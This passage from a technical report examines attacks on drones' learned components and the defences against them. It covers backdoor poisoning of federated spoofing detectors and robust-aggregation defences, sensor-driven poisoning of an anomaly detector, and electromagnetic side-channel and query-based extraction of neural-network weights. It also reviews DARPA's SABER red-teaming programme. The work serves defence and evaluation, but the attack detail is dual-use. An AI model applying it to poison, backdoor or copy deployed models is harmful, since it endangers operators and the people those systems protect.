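where *a*ᵢ is the network's accuracy on the trusted data. The drone's own accuracy report plays no part.

Suppose the median network detects 40% of the altered samples, the MAD is 2 percentage points, and a poisoned network detects 10%. The poisoned network's suspicion score is 15, which multiplies its trust by about two millionths. An honest drone's network that detects 37% has a score of 1.5 and loses no trust. In development runs, this allowance for small differences cut the rate at which the defence flagged honest drones from 20.5% to 0.3%.

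Finally, the coordinator averages the trust with that of earlier rounds, scales each update by the result, and takes the median of the updates for every weight in the network. A few extreme values affect a median much less than an average. The table compares this defence with others when two of the ten drones are malicious.

| Method | How it combines the updates | Ordinary spoofing detected | Lift, percentage points |
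|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Averages all ten | 36.4% | 24.2 |
| Accuracy-weighted averaging | Favours drones that report high accuracy | 35.2% | 30.4 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops extreme values, averages the rest | 48.1% | 7.9 |
| FLTrust | Favours updates that point the same way as the coordinator's own | 46.9% | 7.9 |
| Median | Takes the middle value for each weight | 50.1% | 6.5 |
| Krum | Keeps the one update most similar to its neighbours | 51.7% | 3.3 |
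| Multi-Krum | Averages several such updates | 52.8% | 0.6 |
| Probing alone | Weights drones by trust | 53.1% | 0.4 |
| Probing and median | Weights by trust, then takes the median | 55.6% | −2.7 |

The full defence flagged the malicious drones in every round and an honest drone only once in 288 chances. The lift is negative because the detector accepted slightly fewer triggered samples than an honestly trained one, but the average covers only three runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

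Multi-Krum did almost as well with far less computation, taking 1.4 milliseconds a round compared with 38.6. But the operator has to choose in advance how many attackers it should tolerate. When it was set to tolerate two and faced four, its lift rose to 28.4 points, while the full defence's lift never exceeded 1.1. This is an advantage for probing, although the preprint doesn't test Multi-Krum with a higher setting. Krum had the same setting and stayed at or below 3.3 points.

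The comparison leaves out norm clipping, a common defence in which the coordinator shrinks any update Δ that is larger than a limit *C*, multiplying it by *C*/‖Δ‖. This should counter exaggerated updates, but it would leave a poisoned update of normal size unchanged, and a false accuracy report could still increase that update's weight. FLTrust also rescales updates by size, but it weights them by direction too, so its result is weak evidence of how well clipping alone would work.

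### Uneven fleets and adaptive attackers

Probing depends on honest drones giving similar answers. They did in the main tests, because the researchers had divided one receiver's recordings at random to simulate ten drones. When the share of spoofed samples varied from 19% to 59% between drones, the defence flagged the attackers in only 8% of cases. When it varied from 12% to 72%, the defence never flagged them.

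The cause is the MAD in the suspicion score. If honest drones differ by 15 points instead of 2, the poisoned network in the earlier example has a score of 2 and keeps its full trust. Probing alone then allowed lifts of 23.7 and 24.8 points, about as bad as having no defence. Adding the median reduced these to 6.5 and 10.0, but the median alone reduced them to 7.1 and 10.5. A real fleet would probably be even more uneven, because most drones would rarely meet a spoofer. The median therefore looks like the more dependable part of the defence.

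The researchers also tested an adaptive attacker, who trains the malicious networks to respond to the probes as honest ones would. This raised their trust from almost nothing to near that of an ordinary drone, but it also destroyed the backdoor, because the probes are almost the same as the triggered samples. Even with no defence, the lift fell to −14.3 points. This is encouraging, but the coordinator's probes used the same replacement values as the attacker's trigger, and a real defender would have to guess those values. The researchers did not test attacks on the median and the MAD themselves.

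The coordinator's trusted data also need protection. Cutting them from 6,000 samples to 600 made no difference, but reversing 30% of the labels reduced the share of cases in which the defence flagged the attackers from 100% to 83.3%. A company could protect this small set with the same signatures and records it uses for training photographs.

### Poisoning a detector through its own sensor

If a detector learns from its own sensor after installation, an attacker may be able to poison it without controlling any computer. *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector* (2024) describes an experiment by researchers at Ritsumeikan and Keio universities in Japan. Their detector uses an accelerometer to detect faults in cooling fans. A small neural network learns to reproduce the vibration of a healthy fan. It reproduces unfamiliar vibrations badly, so a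 large error indicates a fault.

Machines often have several normal ways of running. When the average of the incoming data moves far enough from the average seen in training, the detector assumes that it has met a new one and trains another network for it. If *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on are the errors of these networks, the detector raises an alarm only when

min(*e*₁, *e*₂, …) > *θ*,

where *θ* is the alarm threshold. An additional network can only lower the smallest error, so it can remove alarms but never add any.

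During training, the researchers played sound at the accelerometer to make it report vibrations like those of a damaged fan while a healthy one was running. The detector trained a second network on these readings. When the damaged fan ran later, the second network reproduced its vibration well, so the detector classified it as normal. The attacker had to be near the sensor at the right time and know how the fault would appear in its readings.

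The experiment covers one fault on a laboratory bench and gives no success rate, so it is evidence that the attack is possible, but not that it would work reliably on an aircraft. It also assumes that the owner never checks what the detector has learned. A log showing that the detector had trained a second network, when the machine had only one normal mode, would have revealed the attack.

One precaution is to retrain the detector only on data that raised no alarm. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) describes an attack that works despite this rule by changing the sensor readings gradually. Each change is too small to raise an alarm, and retraining on it makes the next one look normal. The slow GPS drift described earlier defeats a navigation filter in much the same way, but the error in a poisoned detector remains after the false signal stops.

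### Whether to keep learning in service

Freezing a detector before release prevents this kind of poisoning, but in tests by Sabir and colleagues it led to roughly ten times as many false alarms in a new place. The measured benefit of federated learning is more modest. Liu and Papadimitratos compared their network with a fixed method that checks GPS against phone-network positions and motion sensors. The fixed method had an AUC of 83.5%, where guessing would score 50%. Their network reached 87.4% with federated training and 86.6% when all the data was collected in one place. At false-alarm rates below 10%, which matter most in flight, collecting the data in one place worked better.

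Their system also has other members test each update on their own data before the coordinator accepts it. This check would help against careless members but, like an ordinary acceptance test, would probably miss a backdoor. Liu and Papadimitratos assume that every member is honest.

An operator could freeze the network and adjust only the alarm threshold at each new location. An attacker could still try to raise the threshold by interfering while the drone collects normal samples, but could change only that one number, rather than the 3,329 weights in the preprint's small network. The operator could limit the damage further by setting a maximum threshold in advance.

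When the network itself needs retraining, a company that owns all its drones has little need for federated learning, because it doesn't have to keep their data private from itself. It can download the raw measurements after landing, apply the same provenance checks as for photographs, and test the new network on known spoofed signals before installing it. Federated learning makes more sense for drones with different owners, who may not want to share their routes, but those owners also have less reason to trust one another. Their drones should keep some checks that do not learn from shared data, such as measuring the direction of the satellite signals, so that a poisoned detector is not the only protection against spoofing.

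## Reading a neural network out of an on-board computer

Model extraction copies a neural network without interfering with it, unlike poisoning and spoofing. An attacker who captures a drone has the memory that stores the network's weights, even if the software prevents them from reading it.

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered neural network weights from two NVIDIA Jetson boards, which are small computers for running neural networks inside devices such as drones and robots. They did this without reading the boards' memory, by measuring the electromagnetic emissions of the graphics processors while the network ran. They presented the work, *BarraCUDA*, at the USENIX Security conference in 2025.

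### How emissions reveal a weight

A processor stores numbers as bits, and changing a bit takes a little current, which produces a faint electromagnetic signal. The signal therefore depends partly on the numbers being processed. Engineers call this kind of unintended information leak a side channel, and researchers have used side channels to recover encryption keys since the 1990s.

A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. The processor cannot do this in a single step, so it calculates a series of partial sums,

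*s*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ₋₁ + *w*ⱼ·*x*ⱼ,

where *x*ⱼ is an input and *w*ⱼ a secret weight. If the attacker knows the input and the previous sum, only the weight is unknown. The attacker can guess a weight, calculate the new sum and predict how strong the signal should be. A simple prediction counts the ones in the sum's binary form. Another counts the bits that change when the new sum replaces the old one.

Suppose the previous sum is zero and the secret weight is 3. Inputs of 1, 3 and 5 give sums of 3, 9 and 15, which contain two, two and four ones. With a guess of 5, the sums would be 5, 15 and 25, which contain two, four and three. If the signal is strongest when the input is 5, the guess of 3 fits better. (A guess of 6 would fit equally well, because doubling a whole number only shifts its bits, so the attacker may need later sums to tell 3 and 6 apart.)

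Real signals are too noisy for three measurements to reveal a weight. The attacker therefore records many runs with different inputs and, for each possible value of the weight, calculates how well the predicted signals correlate with the measured ones. As the noise averages out, the correct value should have the highest correlation.

A 16-bit weight between −5 and 5 has about 35,000 possible values. Finding nine weights one at a time therefore takes about 320,000 guesses, while guessing all nine together would take about 10⁴¹.

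### What BarraCUDA recovered

The main target was a version of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with about 5.3 million parameters.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Type of weight | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit whole number |
| Layers attacked | First two | First |
| Parameters listed as extracted | 9,564 | 316 |
| Measurements needed | Up to 20 million | About 300,000 on average, at most 3 million |
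| Time to collect them | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align them | 1–2 days | 1 day |
| Calculation per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

In the paper's examples, the correct value ranked above all other candidates, so the recovery was exact. The paper is less clear about how many weights the researchers recovered this way. Its summary lists 9,564 parameters for the Jetson Nano, but the text describes extracting a kernel, one of a layer's many small filters, from the first two layers. Recovering 9,564 parameters at six minutes each would take one graphics card about 40 days.

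Even 9,564 parameters are less than 0.2% of the network. Extracting all 5.3 million would take one card about 60 years, or 100 cards about seven months. Horvath and colleagues say that they lack the computing resources for a full extraction, but that a well-funded company or state could have them. Small networks, such as those for ACAS Xu with about 13,000 weights each, would take far less work.

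The attacker also needs favourable conditions. The researchers removed the boards' heatsinks and cooled them with a fan. They knew the network's structure and every input, and for some of the 8-bit weights they had to choose the inputs. They first practised on an identical board with their own weights. However, they did not rely on a software flaw. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow its guidelines on preventing physical access and information leakage.

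### From two layers to a whole network

Horvath and colleagues expected that attacking more layers would not require more measurements. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, November 2026), which has three of the same authors, contradicts this. In a simulation where the attacker received a noise-free signal, the number of measurements needed grew exponentially with the number of layers.

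A copy as accurate as the original took 5,000 simulated measurements for a network with eight layers and 20,000 for one with 11. For ResNet-18, counted here as having 21 layers, 200,000 were not enough. By comparison, the same kind of attack finds a standard encryption key in fewer than ten measurements. With a realistic amount of noise, copying the first layer alone took more than ten million, which is in line with BarraCUDA's 20 million.

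One cause is that errors spread from layer to layer, because the attacker has to calculate the third layer's inputs from the weights already recovered in the first two. Rounding also makes some weights indistinguishable. In 16-bit floating point, numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart. Adding a product of 0.001 or 0.002 to a running sum of 8 therefore gives 8 either way, and the weights behind the two products produce the same signal. Trained networks also reduce the variety in their data from layer to layer, which leaves the attacker with less to compare.

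Recovering a network's exact weights is much harder than making a working copy. With 5,000 perfect measurements, the copy of the eight-layer network matched the original's accuracy, but even with 150,000, some of its weights were wrong. The simulation left out the parameters of the normalisation layers, which a real attacker would need.

BarraCUDA's test networks had random weights, which Qaiss and colleagues show makes them a poor substitute for trained ones. In simulation, every weight recovered from the fourth or fifth layer onwards was wrong in random-weight networks, but the attack got much further into a trained network. The difficulty of reaching deep layers therefore depends on the model. Nobody has yet published a full extraction of a realistic trained network from an on-board computer.

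### Recognising the structure from one recording

An attacker who does not know a network's structure (the type, size and order of its layers) can try to recover that first. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) describes doing this on a Jetson Nano. Each kind of layer takes a different amount of time and produces a different pattern of emissions, so recordings of different networks are easy to tell apart.

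The researchers trained a small neural network to tell which of 15 well-known image classifiers was running in a recording. Given one recording at a time, it was right for 99% of 900 new recordings, compared with about 7% for guessing. But the researchers had slowed the processor to 76 MHz, about a twelfth of its top speed, and used the same board for training and testing. The board also signalled when each run was about to start. The trained network would misidentify any classifier outside the 15.

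The slow clock probably matters less than it seems, because BarraCUDA's recordings at full clock speed also showed clear boundaries between layers. An unusual network structure would make the attack harder, but the attacker could still try to identify the layers one by one.

On desktop graphics cards, attackers may not need to open the case. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, 2021) placed a cheap magnetic sensor within millimetres of the card's power cable and recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of 64 test networks. The signal depended on the kind of operation and not on the numbers involved, so it revealed the network's structure but not its weights.

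### Kraken, close up and from a metre away

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) made weight recovery more efficient by using more of each recording. A network multiplies the same weight by many inputs, often at the same moment. BarraCUDA used only one of these multiplications at a time, while Kraken adds up the predicted signals for a group of them.

On a Jetson Orin Nano, the researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. They targeted the processor's Tensor Cores, specialised circuits that large networks rely on and earlier attacks had not covered. The paper gives the average number of measurements as 100,000 in one sentence and 300,000 in another. Combining three groups reduced the number to about 10,000 for one weight.

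Kraken compares this with the millions of measurements BarraCUDA needed, but BarraCUDA needed only 300,000 on average for 8-bit weights on the same type of board. The basic method may therefore be a modest improvement or none at all. However, the processor in Kraken ran faster and did more work in parallel, which makes the signal harder to read. The researchers still had to choose the inputs, setting three in every four to zero so that only one weight affected each sum.

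They also tried to read weights from a desktop RTX 4090 card running a small language model, with an antenna up to a metre away and a sheet of glass in between. They targeted the eighth weight in each of three groups and assumed that the attacker already knew the first seven. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first out of 5,106 candidates in one group, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. This shows that information about the weights reaches that far, but the researchers say exploiting it "is not yet practical".

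### A captured drone and a drone in flight

The network's structure is probably the easiest part to recover from a captured drone, especially if the maker used a well-known network. The weights of the first layers are also at risk if the attacker can supply known images, for example through the camera's connector. Supplying 20 million images at 30 a second would take nearly eight days, and an attacker can keep a captured drone much longer than that. Kraken could shorten the work if the attacker can control the inputs closely enough. Recovering every weight of a large network is still unproven.

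Horvath and colleagues point out that developers often take a public language model and train only a small set of added weights, so an attacker needs to extract only those. A drone maker who adapts a public image network in a similar way would also leave the attacker fewer weights to extract.

The evidence suggests that reading a network out of a drone's computer would be harder in flight. An attacker would have to keep an antenna about a metre from the moving drone and record two million runs of the network, which would take over 18 hours at 30 frames a second. The Kraken experiment also repeated each input 500 times, which would be difficult in flight because the drone's view keeps changing. A drone's computer uses much less power than a desktop graphics card, so its signal is probably weaker. According to the researchers, a metal shield around the computer would prevent the attack from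 a distance.

All these experiments used development boards or desktop cards, not computers taken from drones. A photograph of a Jetson board in a drone's wreckage would show that somebody had the opportunity to extract a model, but not that they succeeded.

### Copying a model through its answers

The other route needs only the ability to give the model inputs and see its outputs. Take a network with one input and one hidden unit,

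*f*(*x*) = 2·max(0, 3*x* − 6) + 1.

The attacker does not know the numbers and asks for the outputs at 0, 1, 3 and 4. The answers are 1, 1, 7 and 13. The function is flat at first and later rises by 6 for every step of 1. The rising line is 6*x* − 11, and it meets the flat part at *x* = 2. The attacker can now write

*g*(*x*) = 6·max(0, *x* − 2) + 1,

which gives the same answer as *f* for every input. But the original multiplies by 3 and then by 2, while the copy multiplies by 1 and then by 6. Any two positive factors whose product is 6 would work, with the bend still at 2, and no question can reveal which pair the original uses. The copy is equivalent but not identical. This fits the proof mentioned earlier that exact extraction by queries is impossible, though for most purposes the attacker loses nothing.

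Larger networks of this kind also consist of flat pieces joined at bends, with a bend wherever a hidden unit switches on or off. Exact methods search for the bends, work out which unit causes each one and reconstruct the network layer by layer. Qaiss and colleagues report that, as of late 2026, these methods run in polynomial time, so the work does not grow exponentially with the network's size. But they cover only fairly small or simple networks and usually need 64-bit calculations. They do not work on the larger 16-bit image networks in the simulation.

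The attacker needs precise outputs because rounding hides the bends. If *f* rounded its answers to the nearest ten, the output would stay at 0 until *x* reached about 2.67, and the attacker would put the bend in the wrong place. One recent method extends exact extraction to other kinds of network, but besides querying the network, it measures emissions to see which units are on. For large language models, Horvath and colleagues cite a paper that, according to its title, steals only part of a production model.

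An attacker who has captured a drone usually sees even less than the network's rounded numerical outputs, perhaps only a box on a screen or a turn to the left. Extracting a modern tracker exactly from these responses looks unrealistic. Training an approximate copy on the drone's responses to many scenes is much easier and does not require knowing the network's structure, but the copy may be wrong in situations the attacker never tried.

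### What an attacker can do with a copy

The most direct danger of extraction is probably that it helps attackers design evasion attacks. With a copy of the network, an attacker can calculate how each change to a picture affects the output and test thousands of patterns on their own computer before trying one on a real drone. FlyTrap was designed with this kind of white-box access to published trackers, and extraction could provide it for a commercial one. Knowing only the network's structure also helps. Maia and colleagues argue that a substitute with the same structure is more likely to share the original's weaknesses.

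A copy can also reveal something about the training data. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) lists membership inference, which means working out whether particular data was used in training, among the attacks that follow from extraction. A network is often more confident about examples it learned from than about similar new ones. An attacker with photographs of a particular airfield could compare the copy's confidence in them with its confidence in photographs of other airfields to estimate whether the developer had trained on that site. The copy must be close to the original, because a substitute trained on the attacker's own pictures would mostly reflect those pictures.

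The third use is imitation. A competitor could install the copied tracker in its own drones and avoid the cost of collecting and labelling the training data. It would still have to build the cameras and flight controls around the tracker, but it could retrain the copy for different hardware.

### Encryption, secure boot and key erasure

A maker can store the weights in encrypted form, so that someone who removes the memory chip reads only scrambled data. Even a modest processor can decrypt EfficientNet-B0's weights, about 11 megabytes at 16 bits per weight, in under a second when the drone starts. Encrypted storage does not prevent attacks that use the processor's emissions, because the processor has to decrypt the weights before it can multiply by them, and the multiplication produces the emissions. Kurian and colleagues cite an attack that recovered a model with high accuracy from a commercial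 accelerator with encrypted internals.

With secure boot, the processor checks a digital signature on each piece of software before running it. The check starts from a key fixed in the chip, so an attacker cannot replace the software with a program that copies the decrypted weights. Secure boot also makes it harder to slow the processor down or make it signal the start of each run, as in the structure experiment. It would not have stopped BarraCUDA, whose threat model assumes secure software on the target. The maker also has to protect its signing key and keep it for as long as the drones need updates.

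Erasing the decryption key limits how long an attacker can take measurements. If the drone receives the key from the ground station before each flight and keeps it only in memory that needs power, the key disappears when the power goes off and the stored weights become useless. A timer could also erase the key and the decrypted weights after, say, three hours. An attacker who needs ten days of measurements would then get only about 1% of them, even from a drone captured with its power on.

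The timer has to run in hardware that the attacker cannot easily stop, and memory chips can hold data for a short time after losing power. The timer also inconveniences the operator, who cannot restart the network without the ground station. A drone could also erase the key when it detects a crash or an opened case, but a hard landing might trigger the erasure by mistake. None of the experiments described here tested secure boot or key erasure, so readers have to judge the value of these protections from how they work.

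### Hiding the weights while they are in use

Masking changes the calculation itself so that the emissions no longer depend on the weight. The processor picks a random number *r* for each run and splits the weight *w* into two shares, *w* − *r* and *r*. It multiplies each share by the input separately, and the results add up to the right answer:

(*w* − *r*)·*x* + *r·x* = *w·x*.

For an 8-bit weight, the processor calculates with 256 values and wraps from 255 back to 0. If *r* is equally likely to be any of these values, so is *w* − *r*, and an attacker can learn nothing about *w* from either share alone. The attacker has to combine the signals from both shares, which usually takes many more measurements.

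Masking splits each value into two shares, which at least doubles the number of multiplications. Hidden units are a bigger problem, because their output depends on whether the full sum is positive, and neither share shows this. Masking them requires special circuits, and Kurian and colleagues note that existing designs therefore cannot protect chips already on the market. Another defence is to shuffle the order of the multiplications, but this relies on the processor doing them one after another, and graphics processors do many at once.

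Horvath and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a change with less overhead. The processor could start each sum with the bias, a constant it normally adds at the end, instead of with zero. The attacker would then have to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of combinations from about 65,000 to about 4 billion. The change would barely slow the processor, but it does not work for the 8-bit networks, whose biases are in a different format.

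Kurian and colleagues tested a defence that needs no new hardware on Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for running neural networks. They train several versions of each layer with different weights. For every batch of training data, the software picks one version of each layer at random, so that the versions learn to work in any combination. An extra term in the training keeps the versions different from one another. (The paper's formula subtracts the similarity between versions from the quantity being minimised, which would make them more alike, so the minus sign is presumably a mistake.) In use, the chip picks a random combination for every input, so the attacker's measurements mix several weights.

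They measured the effect with a standard leakage test. It compares recordings made with one fixed input against recordings made with random inputs:

*t* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / √(*σ*₁²/*N*₁ + *σ*₂²/*N*₂),

where *μ* is the average signal, *σ*² its variance and *N* the number of recordings in each set. A score above 4.5 counts as a leak. Switching between versions increases the variance and so reduces the score.

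| Network | Protected layers | Versions | Accuracy | Time per input | Drop in peak score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit reader | Both | 2 | 96.6% to 97.2% | 2.2 to 7.5 ms | 2% and 68% |
| Small image classifier | All main layers | 2 | 72.4% to 71.9% | 2.2 to 5.7 ms | 10% in the first layer, 48–93% in the others |
| EfficientNet-EdgeTPU-S | First two | 3 | 87.4% to 87.1% | 19.5 to 62.0 ms | 71% and 49% |

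The loss of accuracy is negligible, but the delay would reduce EfficientNet's speed from 51 images a second to about 16. A drone flying at 15 metres a second would then travel 93 centimetres between images instead of 29.

The benefit is also smaller than it looks from the percentages. Because *t* grows with the square root of the number of recordings, an attacker can make up for a lower score by recording more. After a 71% drop, the attacker needs about 12 times as many recordings to reach the old score, and after a 49% drop, about four times as many. That would turn days of measurement into weeks or months, which could be enough when combined with key erasure, but not on its own.

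In a stronger setting with eight versions, most of the signal from the digit reader's second layer scored below 4.5, but the first layer still reached 42. This test used 20,000 recordings, compared with 100,000 in the earlier tests on the same network. With 100,000, the scores would be about 2.2 times as high, and more of the second layer would probably exceed 4.5. The test measures whether a signal depends on the data, not whether an attacker can recover a weight from it. An adaptive attacker might sort the recordings by version and analyse each group separately.

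### Monitoring the queries

When a model runs on a company's server, the company can limit how many queries each customer makes, round the outputs or add small errors to them. Horvath and colleagues see this as a basic weakness of extracting a model through queries, because the attacker depends on a service that the defender controls.

These limits do not work well for a drone. At 30 images a second, its network answers 108,000 queries in an hour of normal flying, so a cap low enough to stop an attacker would also block normal operation. A monitor could instead look for suspicious inputs, such as the pairs of almost identical inputs used to search for a bend. But successive video frames are also almost identical, so this test would cause many false alarms. Random-looking pictures would be easier to recognise, but an attacker training an approximate copy can use ordinary scenes.

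A maker can at least withhold information that the operator does not need. If the drone shows the bounding box around an object but not the confidence score, each answer reveals less about the network, without affecting the flight. The sources here give no detection or false-alarm rate for query monitoring on a drone. An attacker who has captured the drone can also disconnect its radio, so even a correct alarm would not reach the owner.

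### Why a passive measurement leaves nothing to detect

Every detector described so far looks for something the attack changes, such as a drifting position, a poisoned photograph or a shrinking box. These detectors would miss a probe next to a processor, because it only receives signals. The network gets ordinary images, gives correct answers and runs on unmodified software, so the drone's log would show only that someone had switched it on and left it running.

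The attacker may have to open the case and remove the heatsink, and the drone would spend days processing images without taking off. A switch in the case, a temperature sensor or a check for long periods without movement could each detect part of this and trigger erasure of the key. But the attacker can buy another drone of the same model, find out which sensors it has and practise getting past them. The attacker might also avoid some of these checks by putting a sensor on the power cable, as Maia and colleagues did with desktop computers.

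The owner's only dependable warning is therefore the loss of the drone. A sensible response is to assume that the model is no longer secret, revoke the drone's keys and train a replacement on different data and, if possible, with a different structure. The new model may share weaknesses with the old one, so the maker should also design evasion patterns against the lost model and test them on the new one.

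## DARPA's SABER programme and the practice of AI red-teaming

Most of the experiments so far tested a single attack, and the researchers often had full knowledge of the model or fed inputs to it directly. An air force needs to know whether an enemy without these advantages could make a drone fail its mission. In March 2025 DARPA announced SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a two-year programme to find out. It is building a red team for AI-enabled ground vehicles and drones with rotors. As of December 2026, no results for drones were public, and the drone tests had probably not begun.

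### The gap between the laboratory and the field

Researchers showed as early as 2014 that someone who controls a model's input can manipulate its output. According to DARPA's *SABER* web page, later work confirmed the theoretical risks of data poisoning, printed patches and model stealing, but usually in tests with far more control than a battlefield allows.

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, DARPA's 2025 invitation for companies to bid, explains that researchers often assume the attacker already has the model's weights and can write directly to its input, but an attacker in the field has to obtain the weights or manage without them. A printed pattern also has to work despite weather, glare, changing light, the movement of both the drone and the target, and any processing in the camera.

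A pattern might deceive a detector in 90% of laboratory trials. If the drone sees it from a suitable angle on half of its passes, and the light is good enough on 70% of those, the pattern works on only about 32% of passes. DARPA therefore treats laboratory results as an upper bound. This is reasonable for a single attack, but an enemy could combine several, for example by extracting a model and using the copy to design a better pattern. Nathaniel Bastian, the US Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, says in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that the Defense Department has not fully explored such combinations.

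In 2019, DARPA announced SABER's predecessor, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), to develop defences against broad classes of attack and a theory of why models are vulnerable. GARD also paid for public testing tools, including Armory, a platform for running attacks and defences under the same conditions, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that IBM had started. These tools make it easier to compare defences fairly, but a test on stored pictures cannot show whether an attacker could reach a vehicle's camera or database. Bastian (2025) links to the toolbox in his presentation to bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, but argues that no adequate tools exist for red-teaming under operational conditions.

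He also claims that operational AI red-teaming does not exist, which is too strong. *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* (Cooper, 2024) describes a trial in South Australia in late 2023 in which Australian scientists simulated attacks on British and American robotic ground vehicles. A Pentagon official called the work "rigorous red teaming". Cooper gives no results, so it is unclear how closely the trial examined the vehicles' learned parts. FlyTrap, the umbrella attack, is an academic counterpart, since it worked on unmodified commercial drones in flight. DARPA's narrower claim, that there is no well-developed way to run such tests on deployed military systems, is easier to defend. The Defense Department has six established phases of cybersecurity testing, while Bastian's equivalent list for AI has only three, ending with isolated searches for vulnerabilities.

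### How the exercises work

SABER has three technical teams. The first consists of contractors, who develop attack techniques and combine them into one toolkit. The second provides existing vehicles and drones for testing and acts as the blue team, the defenders. The third is a government team, which may include staff from national laboratories and university research centres. It plans the exercises, carries out the attacks with the contractors' tools and measures their effect. The contractors and the government team form the red team.

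The government team therefore scores attacks that it helped to design. Military testers need people who understand the attacks, but the scores would be more convincing if an independent team checked them.

Each of the two exercises lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week each, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a goal. In the second, it tries to make drones fail reconnaissance or strike missions. The first experiment of each exercise uses only existing tools, to set a baseline, and the later ones add the contractors' tools.

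DARPA wants to learn whether the new tools make a red team more effective. The design cannot fully isolate the tools' effect, because the red team also gains nine months of practice against the same system. A second team that practised for as long with the old tools would separate the two effects, but DARPA describes no such team, and adding one would cost considerably more.

The red team uses four kinds of method. Physical methods change the scene, for example with printed patterns. Adversarial AI exploits weaknesses in the model, cyber methods break into computers, and electronic warfare uses electromagnetic energy to disrupt or deceive sensors. DARPA counts only effects on the AI, so breaking into a vehicle's computer to change the model's weights is in scope, but taking over the steering directly is not.

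Bastian lists eight points at which a red team could attack. The table matches them with the terms used in earlier sections.

| Where the red team attacks | What it does there | Nearest term |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes that will become training data | Changes the surroundings | Data poisoning |
| Sensors | Manipulates them directly | Sensor spoofing |
| Link from sensors to data storage | Corrupts the data on the way | Data poisoning |
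| Training database | Breaks in and alters the data | Hacking, then data poisoning |
| Model in development | Alters the model itself | Model poisoning |
| Data feed to the model in use | Degrades the feed | Jamming or hacking |
| Model in use | Probes it for information | Model extraction |
| Scenes during a mission | Adds a trigger or a printed patch | Backdoor or evasion attack |

The breadth of this list is probably SABER's greatest strength. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian says earlier work has focused too much on the model and too little on the sensors, data links and training process around it.

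Each exercise includes a working pipeline for retraining the model, which the red team may try to poison. The solicitation gives the example of altering a data store so that the model does worse in one environment but still performs well on test ranges. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) promises that poisoned pipelines will be tested but does not guarantee that the blue team will train on the poisoned data. This makes the test more realistic, because a real attacker would also have to get past the owner's checks.

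The drone exercise may reveal little about false satellite signals. DARPA expects the drones to have only ordinary and perhaps thermal cameras, while it expects the ground vehicles to have GPS, lidar and radar as well as cameras. When a bidder asked whether the drones would fly without GPS, DARPA replied only that the systems would have several kinds of sensor. It also told bidders to assume that the drones operate independently, so the exercise will probably not cover swarms.

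### What the red team knows

DARPA will not give the red team passwords, install backdoors in sensors or hand over the model's weights before an attack. But it plans to compare white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. DARPA does not define the last term, which presumably means that the attacker cannot query the model. These plans are compatible if the red team has to break in unaided in some tests and receives information in others.

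Comparing the red team's results at different levels of access to the model could show which protections are worth paying for. Suppose the team makes 40% of missions fail when it has the weights, 35% when it can only query the model, and 10% when it has neither kind of access. Keeping the weights secret would then achieve little on its own, but blocking queries as well would prevent most of the failures.

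DARPA also plans to experiment with how noticeable the attacks are. This matters because the red team's results will depend partly on the decisions of the person supervising the systems, who may step in.

### The ARTE score

DARPA measures progress with a score called AI Red Team Effectiveness, or ARTE:

ARTE = 1 / (θP·*P* + θT·*T* + θC·*C*).

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. If a drone normally completes 90% of its missions and the attack reduces this to 72%, *P* is 0.8. (Bastian's slides put the mission failure rate in the numerator, but *P* would then rise as the attack improved, so this is presumably a mistake.) *T* is the time needed to create and deliver the attack, and *C* is the cost. DARPA scales both between zero and one. The weights θP, θT and θC set the importance of each term and sum to one.

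The table uses weights of 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. All the values are invented.

| Attack | *P* | *T* | *C* | ARTE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.54 | |
| Faster and cheaper | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | +40% |
| More damaging | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.15 | +40% |
| No attack | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | +30% |

DARPA wants the score to exceed the baseline by 10%, 20% and 40% in the second, third and fourth experiments. The faster, cheaper attack meets the final target without doing more damage to the drone. Rewarding this makes sense, since an enemy could use such an attack more often. But someone who reads that the red team became 40% more effective may assume that more missions failed. To gain 40% through damage alone, the red team would have to cut the drone's success rate from 72% to about 39%.

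In the last row, a red team that does nothing spends no time or money, so it scores 2.00 and easily beats the baseline attack. A different scale for time and cost, or different weights, would reduce this problem, and DARPA intends to choose the scale after the baseline experiments. DARPA could also require a minimum amount of damage before scoring an attack.

Bastian describes the inverse of the score as a proxy for security risk, which seems backwards. The inverse is highest when attacks are slow, expensive and ineffective, which is when the risk is lowest.

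DARPA may also change the formula's weights between the two exercises, so a higher score for drones would not prove that they are easier to attack than ground vehicles. The formula leaves out the attacker's level of access, so a white-box attack might outscore a black-box attack only because the red team received the model's weights and saved time. Reporting *P*, *T* and *C* separately for each level of access would be much more informative than the combined score.

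### No defences and few publications

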